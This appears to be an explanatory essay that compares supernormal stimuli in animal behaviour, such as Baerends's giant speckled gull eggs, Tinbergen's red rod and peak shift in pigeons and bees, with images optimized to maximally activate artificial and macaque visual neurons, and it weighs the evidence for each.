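# Supernormal stimuli in animals and optimized images in neural networks: how far the analogy holds

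## What are supernormal stimuli and optimized images, and why compare them?

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated object that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object does. The usual example comes from Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour), who offered birds plaster eggs of various sizes and markings. Most of the birds preferred eggs that were larger and more boldly marked than their own.

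An optimized image is one that a computer synthesizes step by step to raise the response of a chosen neuron. The neuron may be a computing unit in an artificial neural network or a living cell. *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, January 2019) describes such images for cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Among 2,550 natural images, one cell responded most to those of monkeys and monkey faces. It responded far more to an unrealistic synthesized picture of a brown shape with a smaller pinkish blob on top, speckled with dark spots.

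In both cases, an artificial stimulus produces a stronger response than natural ones do, and several researchers now use nearly the same word for both. It is harder to tell whether the two effects have anything more fundamental in common, partly because a bird sitting on an egg and a neuron firing under an electrode are such different responses to measure.

### Releasers, dummies and detectors

An animal's innate reactions tend to depend on only a few features of a situation. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called these features sign stimuli. Much of his evidence came from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring and fight other males that enter their territory. He used dummies, which are objects built to vary the features of a natural object one at a time. Crude models with a red belly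 drew much fiercer attacks than lifelike models without the red. A red back was far less effective than a red belly, so the position of the red also mattered.

Konrad Lorenz, who worked with Tinbergen, originally used "releaser" only for structures and movements, such as the stickleback's belly, whose sole function is to send signals to other members of the species. By that definition a gull's egg has a sign stimulus, its rounded shape, but no releaser. Later writers often drop the distinction and call any triggering feature a releaser. The wider sense suits a comparison with neural networks better, because the photographs that train a network are not signals to it. But it loses Tinbergen's idea that a releaser and the mechanism that responds to it evolved to fit each other, which doesn't happen when engineers train a network on a fixed collection of pictures.

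A detector is any mechanism, in an animal or a network, whose output rises when certain features are present. Tinbergen's "innate releasing mechanism", the part of the nervous system that he thought linked sign stimuli to a reaction, is a detector in this sense. So is a cell in the visual cortex that fires most to edges tilted at 45 degrees. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) uses this example to illustrate the old idea that neurons detect features. The idea is too simple for many cells, because what they detect has no name. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a single neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

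If a response varies in strength, an artificial stimulus can, at least in principle, produce a stronger response than the natural object does. Tinbergen found a graded response in male grayling butterflies, which chase passing females. A white paper model gliding smoothly past drew few chases. Painting the model dark raised the number, and making it flutter raised it just as well. He compared this to a reservoir into which all the stimuli flow, so that only the level matters, but warned that this was only an analogy. An early English account of Lorenz's theory instead describes releasers as keys that unlock innate responses. That comparison leaves little room for supernormal stimuli, since a key that already opens a lock cannot open it any better.

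The butterflies also show that a stimulus is supernormal only for a particular response. Males chased paper models of every colour with equal vigour, but when looking for food they strongly preferred yellow and blue. A dummy that is more effective than the natural stimulus for one response may have no effect on another, and the same restriction applies to an image that a computer has tailored to one neuron.

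### Searching for the strongest image

An artificial neuron receives numbers from the pixels of an image or from neurons in the previous layer. It multiplies each number by a weight set during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation for that image. A living neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Ponce and colleagues counted the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared and subtracted the cell's background activity. Xiao and Kreiman treat an activation as roughly the counterpart of a firing rate. However, biology limits how fast a cell can fire, while many artificial neurons have no upper limit on their activation, and this difference matters for exaggeration.

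Activation maximization is the search for the input that gives a chosen neuron its highest response, usually under some constraint on what the image may look like. In one line:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation when the network receives that image. $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image gains some property the researcher wants to avoid, such as fine-grained noise, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. "Arg max over $x$" means the image that makes the whole bracketed expression largest, and $x^{*}$ is that image.

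For an artificial network, a program can usually find a good solution by gradient ascent. It starts with random noise, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value slightly would increase the quantity being maximized, adjusts all the pixels a little accordingly, and repeats. Training uses the same calculus but changes the network's weights instead of the image.

Nobody can compute those pixel-by-pixel directions for a living cell, because nobody knows all its connections. Ponce and colleagues instead used a second network, an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They showed a monkey 40 generated pictures and scored each by the cell's response. They kept the ten best lists, made thirty new ones by recombining and mutating the old ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds. The generator serves the same purpose as the penalty, because the search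 can only reach pictures that the generator can draw. Penalties and generators are both image priors, constraints that keep a search near images of a certain kind.

A prior can mislead. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, point out that when a generator produces a face, the face may come from the generator and reveal little about the detector. They worked without one, on a model that predicts brain scans from video, and their target was a whole brain region at a time. Their objective had three terms:

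- the average predicted activity of the target region, which the program tried to raise
- the average predicted activity of the rest of the cortex, which it subtracted, because images optimized without this term tended to drive many regions at once
- a small multiple of the image's energy across spatial frequencies, which it also subtracted, to hold down fine texture

The optimized image for the region that responds to faces had features such as eyes and a nose ridge. The region's predicted activity was 0.34 for this image, about four times the 0.08 predicted for a portrait photograph. Bladon and Bent did not record any brain activity to test these predictions. They also compared the optimized image with only one photograph, and another portrait might have had a higher predicted response.

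Xiao and Kreiman used a much stricter criterion. They ran all 1,431,167 pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, through their network and reserved the term "super stimuli" for images that produced a higher activation than every one of them. In their worked example, the best ImageNet picture gave an activation of 40.55 and the optimized image gave 72.42. Experiments on living cells test far fewer pictures, typically between 100 and 10,000, because recordings stay stable for a limited time. Xiao and Kreiman estimate that the strongest picture in a sample of that size usually falls well short of the strongest in ImageNet. The claim that an optimized image is stronger than any photograph tested is therefore weaker for a monkey's cell than for an artificial neuron.

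An optimized image may not be the one that drives a neuron hardest. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) studied an artificial neuron that had come to respond to faces. It ranked test pictures by how strongly the neuron responded to them, and separately computed an optimal image of fixed overall magnitude. The ranking may pick up noise. The computation may stop at a local peak, where no small change to the image strengthens the response, although a quite different image would produce a stronger one. The response to the image a search finds is therefore a lower bound on how strongly the neuron can respond.

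### Who has drawn the comparison

Ponce and colleagues put "super stimuli" in the title of their preprint and suggest that they may have produced images more effective for a given neuron than anything the animal would ever encounter. That is close to the ethologists' definition, yet the preprint's main reference list includes no work on supernormal stimuli in animal behaviour. Their explanation comes from neuroscience, where cells may respond to abstract dimensions along which objects differ rather than to the objects themselves. Bladon and Bent write of "the classic feature-visualization super-stimulus phenomenon" and cite earlier work on neural networks and visual neurons for it. In this literature the term now means little more than an image that evokes a stronger response than natural images do.

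The explicit comparison with animals comes from *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019), a paper on the cognitive science of art. Evans examined images optimized for neurons in the middle layers of a network, which seem to code for things like pointed dog snouts and the tops of screws. He wrote that these images resemble the superstimuli of animal research because they are simplified, unlike anything in the training data, and intensely activating. He cited an encyclopedia article on supernormal stimuli and an essay on art by Vilayanur Ramachandran and William Hirstein, but did not compare the animal and network data himself. He also defined a "superstimulus property", which an image has when it activates features of a recognition system more than the training images do. This baseline is convenient for a network because its training images are on file, whereas there is no record of every egg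 that shaped the responses of a gull species.

Evans uses the comparison in an argument about how humans came to make art. He thinks general abilities are enough, without the special instinct or learned visual language that others have proposed. His evidence is that networks trained to label photographs, with very little art among them, can generate images with some of the qualities of art. Activation maximization produces abstract forms and something like caricature, and a related technique called style transfer redraws the content of one picture in the textures of another. He calls the combination "sensory optimization". It is a step-by-step search for a certain pattern of activation, and its products have the superstimulus property and differ in medium or style from the training images. He hypothesizes that any system with human-level vision that can carry out such a search can understand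 and make basic visual art, and that humans can carry it out by trial and error, helped by planning and by what earlier artists had worked out.

The argument is weakest when it is extended to humans, because a program can read the neuron's activation at every stage of the search and an artist cannot. Evans grants that it is unclear whether people are aware, even subconsciously, of how strongly their own detectors respond. He suggests that they instead judge how typical a thing looks, or how well a feature sets it apart from other things. A painter who maximized typicality would end up near the average horse rather than an exaggerated one, whereas a painter who stressed distinguishing features would move towards caricature. Evans reports no experiment on which judgement artists use, if either.

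### Three claims under one word

Calling optimized images analogous to supernormal stimuli may mean only that, in both cases, an artificial object draws a stronger response than the natural objects the animal or neuron ordinarily meets. For networks, part of this follows from logic alone. If a search covered every possible image and found the best, its result could not score below the best photograph, because the photographs are among the images searched. The size of the gap and the appearance of the best image are still informative. Ethologists had no such guarantee because they built dummies by hand and tried them one after another, so a dummy that draws a stronger response than a real egg is a more surprising find.

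The analogy may also mean that the two effects have the same cause. Evolution and training would each shape a detector on what the animal or network encounters, and leave its response to everything else largely unconstrained. The suggestion by Ponce and colleagues about abstract dimensions fits this well, since a cell whose response rises steadily in one direction could keep responding more strongly beyond the range of faces the monkey has seen. The claim fails if either effect has a separate explanation. For instance, birds might benefit from favouring large eggs, or an optimized image might work through quirks of a single network that have little to do with the feature being studied.

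Finally, the analogy may offer a lesson about proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what matters and agree with it under ordinary conditions. A nesting bird can usually recognize eggs by their size and markings, but these cues can mislead it when an experimenter introduces a plaster egg. Some artificial neurons have an equally clear target, such as the output neuron that labels loudspeakers. Xiao and Kreiman optimized an image for that neuron, and the result has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but doesn't depict a realistic one. A cell that responds to centipedes, trucks and bridges is a harder case, because nobody can say what it should indicate, or therefore that an image activates it in error.

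The lesson could hold even if the causes differ, since a measure can fail to track its target for many reasons. It could also fail when the causes are the same, if a strong response in one neuron never affects behaviour. A bird that prefers the dummy egg sits on it, but the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a small mark while the pictures were shown, so their task did not test whether the neurons' responses changed what they did.

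## What did the animal experiments find?

Some of the earliest results came from birds' eggs. The ringed plover, a small shorebird that nests on open sand, lays light brown eggs with darker spots. In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus offered nesting plovers dummy eggs and found that the birds preferred ones with black spots on a white background. *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* (Noble and Lehrman, 1940) reports that the plovers also accepted spotted eggs of many other colours but would not incubate unspotted ones. The birds thus preferred spots that stood out more than natural ones, but the preferred dummies had both a paler background and darker spots than real eggs, so we can't tell from this preference which difference mattered.

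Tinbergen's best-known example was the oystercatcher, a shorebird. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), he describes offering it an egg of its own normal size, one the size of a herring gull's egg, and a dummy twice as long as the gull's egg. It chose the largest most of the time. This shows a preference for larger eggs, but not the size at which that preference would end, because nothing larger was offered.

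A dummy egg is supernormal only if a bird prefers it to the real egg. Willingness to sit on it is not enough, because gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will incubate all sorts of rounded objects, and Tinbergen wrote that the objects' size or colour can vary within very wide limits. Retellings often leave out the comparison with the real egg. *Summary classic ethology*, an online psychology text, gives the example of a gigantic egg that "also triggered" the egg-retrieval response Lorenz studied in greylag geese. The text calls this egg supernormal, but "also triggered" means only that the geese accepted it, not that they preferred it.

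### Measuring an egg's features on one scale

Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, set out to measure such preferences in the herring gull, which rolls a displaced egg back into its nest with its bill. According to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999), Baerends's group at Groningen studied these gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Baerends painted about two hundred dummy eggs with different patterns, and the University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs* also mentions glass, square and giant eggs. In the basic test, the researchers put two dummies beside a nest and noted which one the gull retrieved first.

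A single choice shows which dummy egg a gull prefers, but not how strongly. An experimenter can use size to measure the strength of the preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gull prefers a green dummy to a brown one of the same size. The experimenter keeps the green dummy and offers larger and larger brown ones until the gull chooses either about equally often. If the brown dummy is then a quarter longer than the green one, changing the colour from brown to green has the same effect on the gull's choice as making the dummy a quarter longer. The same procedure works for speckling, so the effects of colour and speckling can both be expressed as differences in size.

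If the features act independently, the total attraction of a dummy is a sum:

$$V = s + c + p$$

Here $V$ is the dummy's total value to the gull, and $s$, $c$ and $p$ are the contributions of its size, ground colour and pattern of speckles. The gull tends to retrieve the dummy with the higher $V$. An experimenter can test whether the contributions simply add. If they do, and green makes up for a quarter of an egg's length when both dummies are speckled, it should make up for the same length when both are plain.

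According to the ethologists' rule of heterogeneous summation, features of different kinds contribute separately to a response, and their contributions add up. Alfred Seitz proposed the rule after working with a cichlid fish. Tinbergen reports that males of this species attacked crude dummies that were flattened from side to side, glossy silver or blue, and dotted with bright spots. In sticklebacks, Tinbergen similarly found that a model in the head-down threat posture had more effect on a male than a level one, whether or not its belly was red. Posture therefore had its own effect, in addition to that of colour. This supports only part of the rule, because it doesn't show how much each feature contributes or whether the contributions simply add.

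Baerends's group took the further step by varying size, shape, colour and speckling at the same time. The results suggested that each feature did add its own amount to a dummy's power to elicit retrieval, according to the psychologist Juan Delius (1984), who reviewed *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, the group's monograph of 1982. He lists these preferences:

| Feature | More effective | Less effective |
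|---|---|---|
| Size | larger dummies, up to twice the normal length | smaller dummies, down to half the normal length |
| Shape | the proportions of a normal egg | cylinders and prisms, although gulls still retrieved and incubated them |
| Ground colour | green, followed by brown | yellow, then blue, then red |
| Speckling | many small, dark speckles on a light ground | fewer, larger or paler speckles |

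Size and speckling fit the usual idea of exaggeration, since the gulls preferred more of both than real eggs have. Shape doesn't fit it, because a dummy that was unusually long or broad for its size did slightly worse than one with normal proportions. The colour results are harder to explain. Green came first, although brown was close to the most common natural ground colour. Blue came second to last, although it matched the hue of some rare natural eggs. The worst colours made gulls break off incubation.

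The colour result also needs some caution. Noble and Lehrman cite a 1937 report by Goethe, a German ornithologist, that herring gulls hesitate before green eggs, though most will brood them. This seems to conflict with green's first place in the Groningen tests, but the greens in the two studies may have differed. Delius regrets that Baerends's group did not relate their paints to the colour scales they had used to describe real eggs. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how far the most attractive green was from the colour of any natural egg.

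### The egg that beat the real one

The clearly supernormal dummy egg combined several of these preferred features. It was 50% larger than a normal egg, with the usual proportions and dense dark speckling on a green background, and gulls preferred it to real eggs. Summation explains why such a combination should work, since each feature needs to supply only part of the advantage. It also means that a surplus in one feature can make up for a deficit in another.

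The green dummy started at a disadvantage, because the group's standard dummies, which were meant to imitate natural eggs, were less effective than real eggs. Delius found the monograph's explanation for this inadequate. Noble and Lehrman had found the same problem in laughing gulls, a North American species. They made plaster eggs of the same size as real ones and about the same weight, and painted them to match closely, but the gulls chose the real eggs in all six tests. Noble and Lehrman suspected they had failed to copy some trace of colour or texture, or possibly the smell.

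Some of the experiments that people cite as evidence for supernormal eggs compare dummies only with each other. If a bird prefers a large dummy to a normal-sized one, that shows that size matters, but the bird might still prefer a real egg to both. The claim about the green, speckled dummy is stronger because it rests on a comparison with real eggs.

The gulls generally preferred larger eggs, but their response did not keep rising with size. They also had a weaker tendency to favour eggs of normal size, which Baerends's group attributed to fear after watching how the birds behaved near the biggest dummies. This explanation is plausible, since a dummy twice as long as a normal egg, with the same proportions, has eight times the volume. If so, each choice reflected two competing reactions, and the gull's internal response to large eggs might still be growing at sizes where its behaviour no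 longer shows it.

Some of these preferences may have been learned. When the researchers made gulls incubate a peculiar dummy, the birds learned its features and later preferred to retrieve it, unless those features conflicted with a strong spontaneous preference. Noble and Lehrman pointed out that experiments on wild gulls cannot separate learned preferences from innate ones. They suggested removing the eggs of first-time breeders at the moment of laying.

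The group chose each test in the light of earlier ones, which they called "playing chess with the gulls". Delius accepted their arguments that this was better than putting every bird through the same fixed series. But he complained that they never explained their rules for choosing tests well enough for others to repeat the procedure easily, and that the printed test records suggested a good deal of arbitrariness. He also thought that a modern scaling program could have described the preferences more briefly. The findings that gulls prefer large size and dense speckling rest on many seasons of work and are probably reliable. The claim that the contributions of different features add exactly is less secure, because it depends on the details of a procedure that is hard to reproduce.

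Position can also distort such tests. Noble and Lehrman tested eggs, nest and nest site against one another to rank how strongly each attracted laughing gulls. When they moved the eggs further from the site, the site became more attractive relative to the eggs. They warned that their ranking held only for the distances they had used. In their tests of egg colour, they put two nests side by side on the old site and swapped the clutches after each choice, so that they would not mistake a gull's attachment to one spot for a preference for one kind of egg.

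### A red rod instead of a bill

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck published a series of experiments in which they showed chicks models of the head and bill and counted the pecks. Their most successful model was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip. Chicks pecked at it more than at an accurate three-dimensional model of a parent's head.

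The rod differs from a real bill in several ways: it is thinner, red all over and banded, and it has no head attached. Other experiments help to separate the effects of these differences. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* notes that in the 1950 work a long, thin version of the herring gull's bill drew more responses than a normal one, so shape had an effect of its own. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the white bands worked by adding contrast. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* supports this idea, reporting that chicks of this related bird responded more to a model beak when it had a contrasting spot. The chicks also pecked more at a red beak tipped with black, the parents' winter colour, than at a plain red one, the colour in the breeding season. The more effective beak was therefore a natural one that chicks do not ordinarily see when their parents feed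 them.

The effect of the red rod is one of the better supported findings because it appears in several species. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, studied it over three breeding seasons on the Welsh island of Flat Holm. She also cites earlier work in which chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls responded supernormally. Adults of these three species have no red spot on the bill, so the effect cannot depend on having a parent with one. Her experiments gave little support to Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation of the effect, but the effect can exist even if that explanation is wrong.

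As with the grayling butterflies, the effect was specific to one response. According to Ross-Smith, Conover and Miller (1981) found that ring-billed gull chicks pecked vigorously at rod models but stayed relatively quiet, while they gave peeping calls to models that resembled real heads.

Ross-Smith found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of objects, then adjusted quickly as they gained experience. So a chick that responds strongly to the rod in the first days after hatching may not respond the same way once it has learned what its parents look like.

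### The red patch, retold and retested

The best-documented problem in this literature is in a different experiment on the same chicks. Before 1950, there was little evidence that the red patch mattered. Goethe had shown chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest shortly after hatching pecked 66 times at the bill with the red patch and 26 times at the other, and he tested two more chicks that had hatched in an incubator. Tinbergen wrote that these experiments had proved the effect of the patch "beyond doubt", a strong conclusion to draw from four chicks. He also suggested trying patches of other colours and in other places.

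Tinbergen's own experiment used cardboard heads with yellow beaks and patches that varied in colour and position. In the original data, chicks pecked most at the black patch, although textbooks often cite the experiment as showing that they prefer red. In a 2009 essay, Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, compared the published accounts with a summary of the data that had survived there (abstract reproduced on a blog by Machteld, 2013). The accounts had moved further from the data over the years and differed on how and when the experiment took place and what it found.

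Tinbergen attributed the unexpected result to having shown the red-patched head more often than any other. He later treated this as a mistake in method and adjusted the figures, then described the experiment as if he had presented all the heads equally often. His correction assumed that chicks lose interest in a model they see repeatedly, which would make the average response to red too low. This assumption was reasonable but untested at the time.

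ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, put it to the test with replicas of the original models. First they repeated what Tinbergen had actually done and showed the red-patched head more often than the others. Red again failed to come first. Then they ran the experiment he had only described, with every head presented equally often. The ranking of the other heads stayed the same, but red moved to the top. They also found that interest in the red model had fallen disproportionately in the first experiment, where chicks saw it most. Tinbergen's corrected figures were a reasonable match for the new results.

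The preference for a red patch therefore still holds, but the evidence for it comes from the new data, not the old. *Nature* headlined its news story "Classical behavioural studies flawed", according to the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009). That headline could easily suggest that the preference itself had disappeared. Ten Cate's own remarks to the magazine, reposted on the photo blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, were about how the results had been reported across papers. He said that the changes from one paper to the next were small but added up, and that some of them made the result look simpler and more clear-cut than it had been.

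Even the corrected result leaves it somewhat unclear what the chicks respond to. Black was more attractive than red in the original data, possibly because black contrasts strongly with yellow. Brightness also matters, as the title of Delius and Thompson's *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* indicates. The finding that chicks prefer red therefore applies to particular painted models under particular lighting, and may not hold for every shade of red.

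These findings do not directly undermine the red rod result, because the re-examined experiment compared patches on beaks of normal shape and the rod was tested in a separate series. But the replication revealed a risk that applies to both. If an experimenter shows a natural-looking model many times and an odd one only a few times, the chicks may tire of the natural one, making the odd one look supernormal. Showing each model equally often guards against this, as does independent work on other species.

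### How far the response can go

The silver-washed fritillary is an orange butterfly whose males chase females in flight. From a distance, a female's beating wings produce a flicker of orange. In experiments published in 1958, Magnus showed males moving dummies and varied the flicker rate. Males responded more strongly as the flicker became faster, well beyond the rate of a real female's wings. A plain orange paper model could also attract males more than a live, receptive female with normal markings, so the markings were not needed to attract them.

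The response seems to have stopped rising only near the male's flicker fusion threshold, the rate at which the eye can no longer separate one flash from the next. This threshold can be very high in insects. In the common green bottle fly it exceeds 180 flashes a second, and in a related fly it may double when the temperature rises above 30 °C. Beyond the threshold, a faster dummy no longer looks faster to the animal, so it cannot be a stronger stimulus of the same kind.

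The limit appears to come from the male butterfly's eye. Within the range the eye can register, his preference for faster wingbeats seems to have no upper limit. If males had inherited a preference for the wingbeat of a healthy female, their interest should have peaked near that rate and then fallen. Herring gulls, by contrast, could see the largest dummy eggs clearly, and something else, perhaps fear, limited their response.

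The butterfly result deserves to be checked against the original study more often than it is. Ross-Smith, for instance, cites Magnus through a 1993 paper by other researchers. That is normal for an old study in German, but the history of the red patch shows how a result can change as people repeat it. The main finding is that males prefer a faster flicker than occurs in nature. The upper limit is harder to establish, because it depends on matching the males' behaviour to a separate fact about their eyes.

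Ross-Smith describes supernormal preferences as favoring exaggeration in one direction, but not necessarily without limit. In widowbirds, one of her examples, females respond more strongly to males with artificially lengthened tails than to males with natural ones. A long tail, a large egg and a fast flicker each exaggerate a feature that already varies among natural objects.

Other examples are harder to describe as exaggeration, because the females prefer a trait that males of their own species lack. Male least auklets, small seabirds of the North Pacific, have no crest, but females prefer males with crests like those of two related species. Males of the tropical frog *Physalaemus pustulosus* add a suffix to their mating call. Females of a related species, *P. coloradorum*, prefer calls with such a suffix, though their own males never produce one.

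## Why would an animal respond most to something it never meets?

No two eggs look exactly alike, so a gull that retrieved only copies of the eggs it already knew would soon lose some of its own. Like other animals, a gull that responds to one stimulus also responds to others that resemble it, which is called generalization. A generalization gradient is a curve that shows how strongly an animal responds to stimuli as they differ more from the one it was trained on. In the standard example, given in the university course text *Attention & Categorization*, Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disk of one colour, then showed them other colours. The curve was roughly bell-shaped, with the most pecks at the trained colour and fewer on either side.

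This explains why a gull accepts a plaster egg, but not why it might prefer one to its own. A bell-shaped gradient is highest at the familiar stimulus, so any change to that stimulus should weaken the response. A supernormal stimulus can exist only if something shifts the peak away from the familiar stimulus or keeps the response from falling.

### A colour that never earned a reward

Hanson (1959) rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disk lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm), a yellowish green. They got nothing for pecking at a second wavelength, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group. He then tested the birds at 13 wavelengths. According to *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training* (Gray, 1970), 21 of the 24 birds responded most to a wavelength below 550 nm, away from the unrewarded light. Each group's average response peaked at 540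 nm, a colour that had never earned the birds a reward. Psychologists call this effect peak shift.

Kenneth Spence had published a theory in 1937 that predicts it. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Non-reward builds up an inhibition that spreads in the same way from the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response is the first curve minus the second. With invented heights, and a width (standard deviation) of 15 nm for both bell curves, the response at wavelength $x$ after training with 550 and 560 nm is

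$$R(x) = e^{-(x-550)^2/(2\cdot 15^2)} \;-\; 0.6\,e^{-(x-560)^2/(2\cdot 15^2)}$$

At the rewarded wavelength, 550 nm, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.48, which leaves 0.52. At 544 nm, excitation is only slightly lower, at 0.92, because a bell curve is nearly flat at the top. Inhibition falls more, to 0.34, because 550 nm lies on the steep part of its curve. The difference at 544 nm is 0.58, the highest at any wavelength, so the peak has moved 6 nm away from the unrewarded light.

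Keeping the same heights and widths and moving only the unrewarded wavelength gives a prediction for each of Hanson's groups:

| Unrewarded wavelength | Predicted peak | Predicted height of peak | Peak of Hanson's average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 550 nm | 1.00 | 550 nm |
| 555 nm | 545 nm | 0.47 | 540 nm |
| 560 nm | 544 nm | 0.58 | 540 nm |
| 570 nm | 546 nm | 0.80 | 540 nm |
| 590 nm | 549 nm | 0.98 | 540 nm |

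Spence's theory predicts the direction of movement correctly in every case. It predicts the distance less accurately, since by the theory the 590 nm group should hardly have moved. Wider curves would fit that group better, and the theory doesn't specify their width in advance.

Hanson claimed that the shift grew as the unrewarded wavelength came closer to the rewarded one. Ghirlanda and Enquist (1999), in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, accept this and say his data fit their own model, which predicts it. Gray disputes it, because all four average gradients have the same peak. The disagreement may come partly from the test's use of only 13 wavelengths. A peak between two of them would not show up, and differences of a few nanometres between groups could have gone unnoticed.

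The height of the peak is a more serious problem. Subtracting one curve from another can only lower it, so Spence's theory predicts weaker responding at the new peak than control birds show at 550 nm, and the weakest responding of all in the 555 nm group. Gray reports that the results did not confirm the predicted lowering. Hanson's birds in fact pecked more at their new peak than the control birds did at theirs. Training with an unrewarded stimulus often raises responding to the rewarded one, an effect called behavioural contrast, which simple subtraction cannot account for. The theory therefore explains why animals prefer an unfamiliar stimulus but not why they respond to it so vigorously.

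The theory also predicts that the weakest response lies beyond the unrewarded stimulus, mirroring peak shift. This is hard to see in ordinary experiments because pigeons already peck so little at the unrewarded light that the count has little room to fall. In 1965, Guttman first rewarded pecks at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nm to raise responding across the range. He then trained six birds to tell 550 from 560 nm. Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduce his curve, whose lowest point is shifted away from the rewarded wavelength, as predicted.

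### Where the shift does not appear

If peak shift explains supernormal stimuli, they should occur only where peak shift can. One requirement is an unrewarded stimulus on the same dimension as the rewarded one. For example, pigeons that learn to peck at a coloured disk and ignore a dark one still respond most to the trained colour. For peak shift to explain a supernormal egg colour, there would have to be a natural object of a different colour that the bird has reason to ignore, such as the ground around the nest.

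Peak shift also depends on how the animal is trained. Gray describes an experiment in which Terrace taught pigeons to ignore the unrewarded light with almost no mistakes, by showing it for only two seconds at first and gradually lengthening the exposure. These birds had no peak shift, a result that Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, also obtained with a simple network model. Honig found no shift when the two stimuli appeared side by side instead of one after the other. In another experiment by Terrace, the shift faded with practice. All four of his birds showed it after 30 training sessions, two after 45, and one after 60. Four pigeons are a small sample, but if the pattern is general, it is hard to explain the preferences of adult birds by peak shift, because a herring gull that has bred for several seasons has had far more than 60 sessions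 with its eggs and nest.

Peak shift may also be less reliable on some dimensions than on others. Most early demonstrations used pigeons and coloured lights. Two studies had found peak shift with tilted lines, but three attempts at Gray's university had failed. He tried again with 15 pigeons, rewarding pecks at a vertical line but not at one tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees. None showed a peak shift, although behavioural contrast appeared. Gray pointed out that journals rarely publish negative results, so nobody could say how many other failures had gone unpublished.

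A more recent test used bumblebees. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) asked whether apparent optimism in bees comes from a change in their generalization gradients. Their artificial flowers came in six colours, A to F, from green to blue in roughly equal steps as a bee sees them. In the first experiment, bees learned that colour C held sugar solution and colour F only water. They then met 24 unrewarded flowers, four of each colour, and the researchers counted each bee's first 20 choices. Bees visited colour B, which lies on the other side of C from F, about as often as C. Strang and Muth describe this as a relatively weak peak shift.

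Even that may overstate the result, since equal visits to B and C do not show that the peak was at B. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, distinguish peak shift from area shift, in which the peak stays where it was but animals respond more on the side away from the unrewarded stimulus. The bees' choices fit area shift at least as well as peak shift. Half the bees had received a drop of strong sugar solution just before the test, and their tendency towards B was even weaker.

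In the second experiment the bees met only the rewarded colour. They showed no shift, as Spence's theory predicts, but they had also not learned the colour well and did not clearly prefer it to A or D. In the third experiment, Strang and Muth rewarded colour D and left F unrewarded, so the two were now closer together. Bees strongly preferred D, visiting it on average about three more times than C in their first 20 choices, and the shift disappeared. Before the experiment, Strang and Muth had reasoned that closer colours might increase the shift, by making the two curves overlap more, or remove it, by making both curves narrower. Because the theory allowed either result, this one gives it little support. A simpler possible explanation is that rewarded and unrewarded flowers were displayed together during training, the arrangement that abolished the shift in Honig's pigeons.

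### Selection that punishes only one kind of mistake

Peak shift depends on an individual animal's experience. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, looked to the history of the species instead. Natural selection can correct a response only through mistakes that animals make. A gull deciding what to roll back into its nest often encounters small objects such as pebbles and bits of broken shell, and a bird that wastes time on them may raise fewer chicks. It never encounters eggs of twice the normal length, so how strongly it would respond to one doesn't affect how many offspring it leaves. Selection therefore weakens the response to objects that are too small but doesn't limit the response to objects that are too large.

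The situation resembles Hanson's experiment, with lost offspring in place of lost grain. In both, the stimulus to avoid lies on one side of the stimulus to accept. But Staddon's argument doesn't need bell curves or subtraction, and it can cover responses an animal performs without training.

The absence of a penalty allows a stronger response to giant eggs but doesn't require one. A gull whose response levelled off just above the normal size, or fell again, would do equally well. Explaining why gulls prefer the giant egg therefore requires a second premise about how the response works inside the animal. For instance, the simplest mechanism that favours normal eggs over small ones may be one whose output increases with size. Staddon's asymmetry would then explain why evolution never added an upper limit.

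If this argument is right, supernormal stimuli should be missing wherever animals regularly meet misleading objects on both sides of the normal range and are harmed by responding to them. A songbird whose nest often receives a cuckoo's larger egg is at risk if it prefers large eggs. It should prefer a size near that of its own eggs, or at least have a weaker preference for large ones than related species that cuckoos leave alone. Male silver-washed fritillaries would likewise have an upper limit to the wingbeat rate they prefer if another orange insect with faster wings often misled them.

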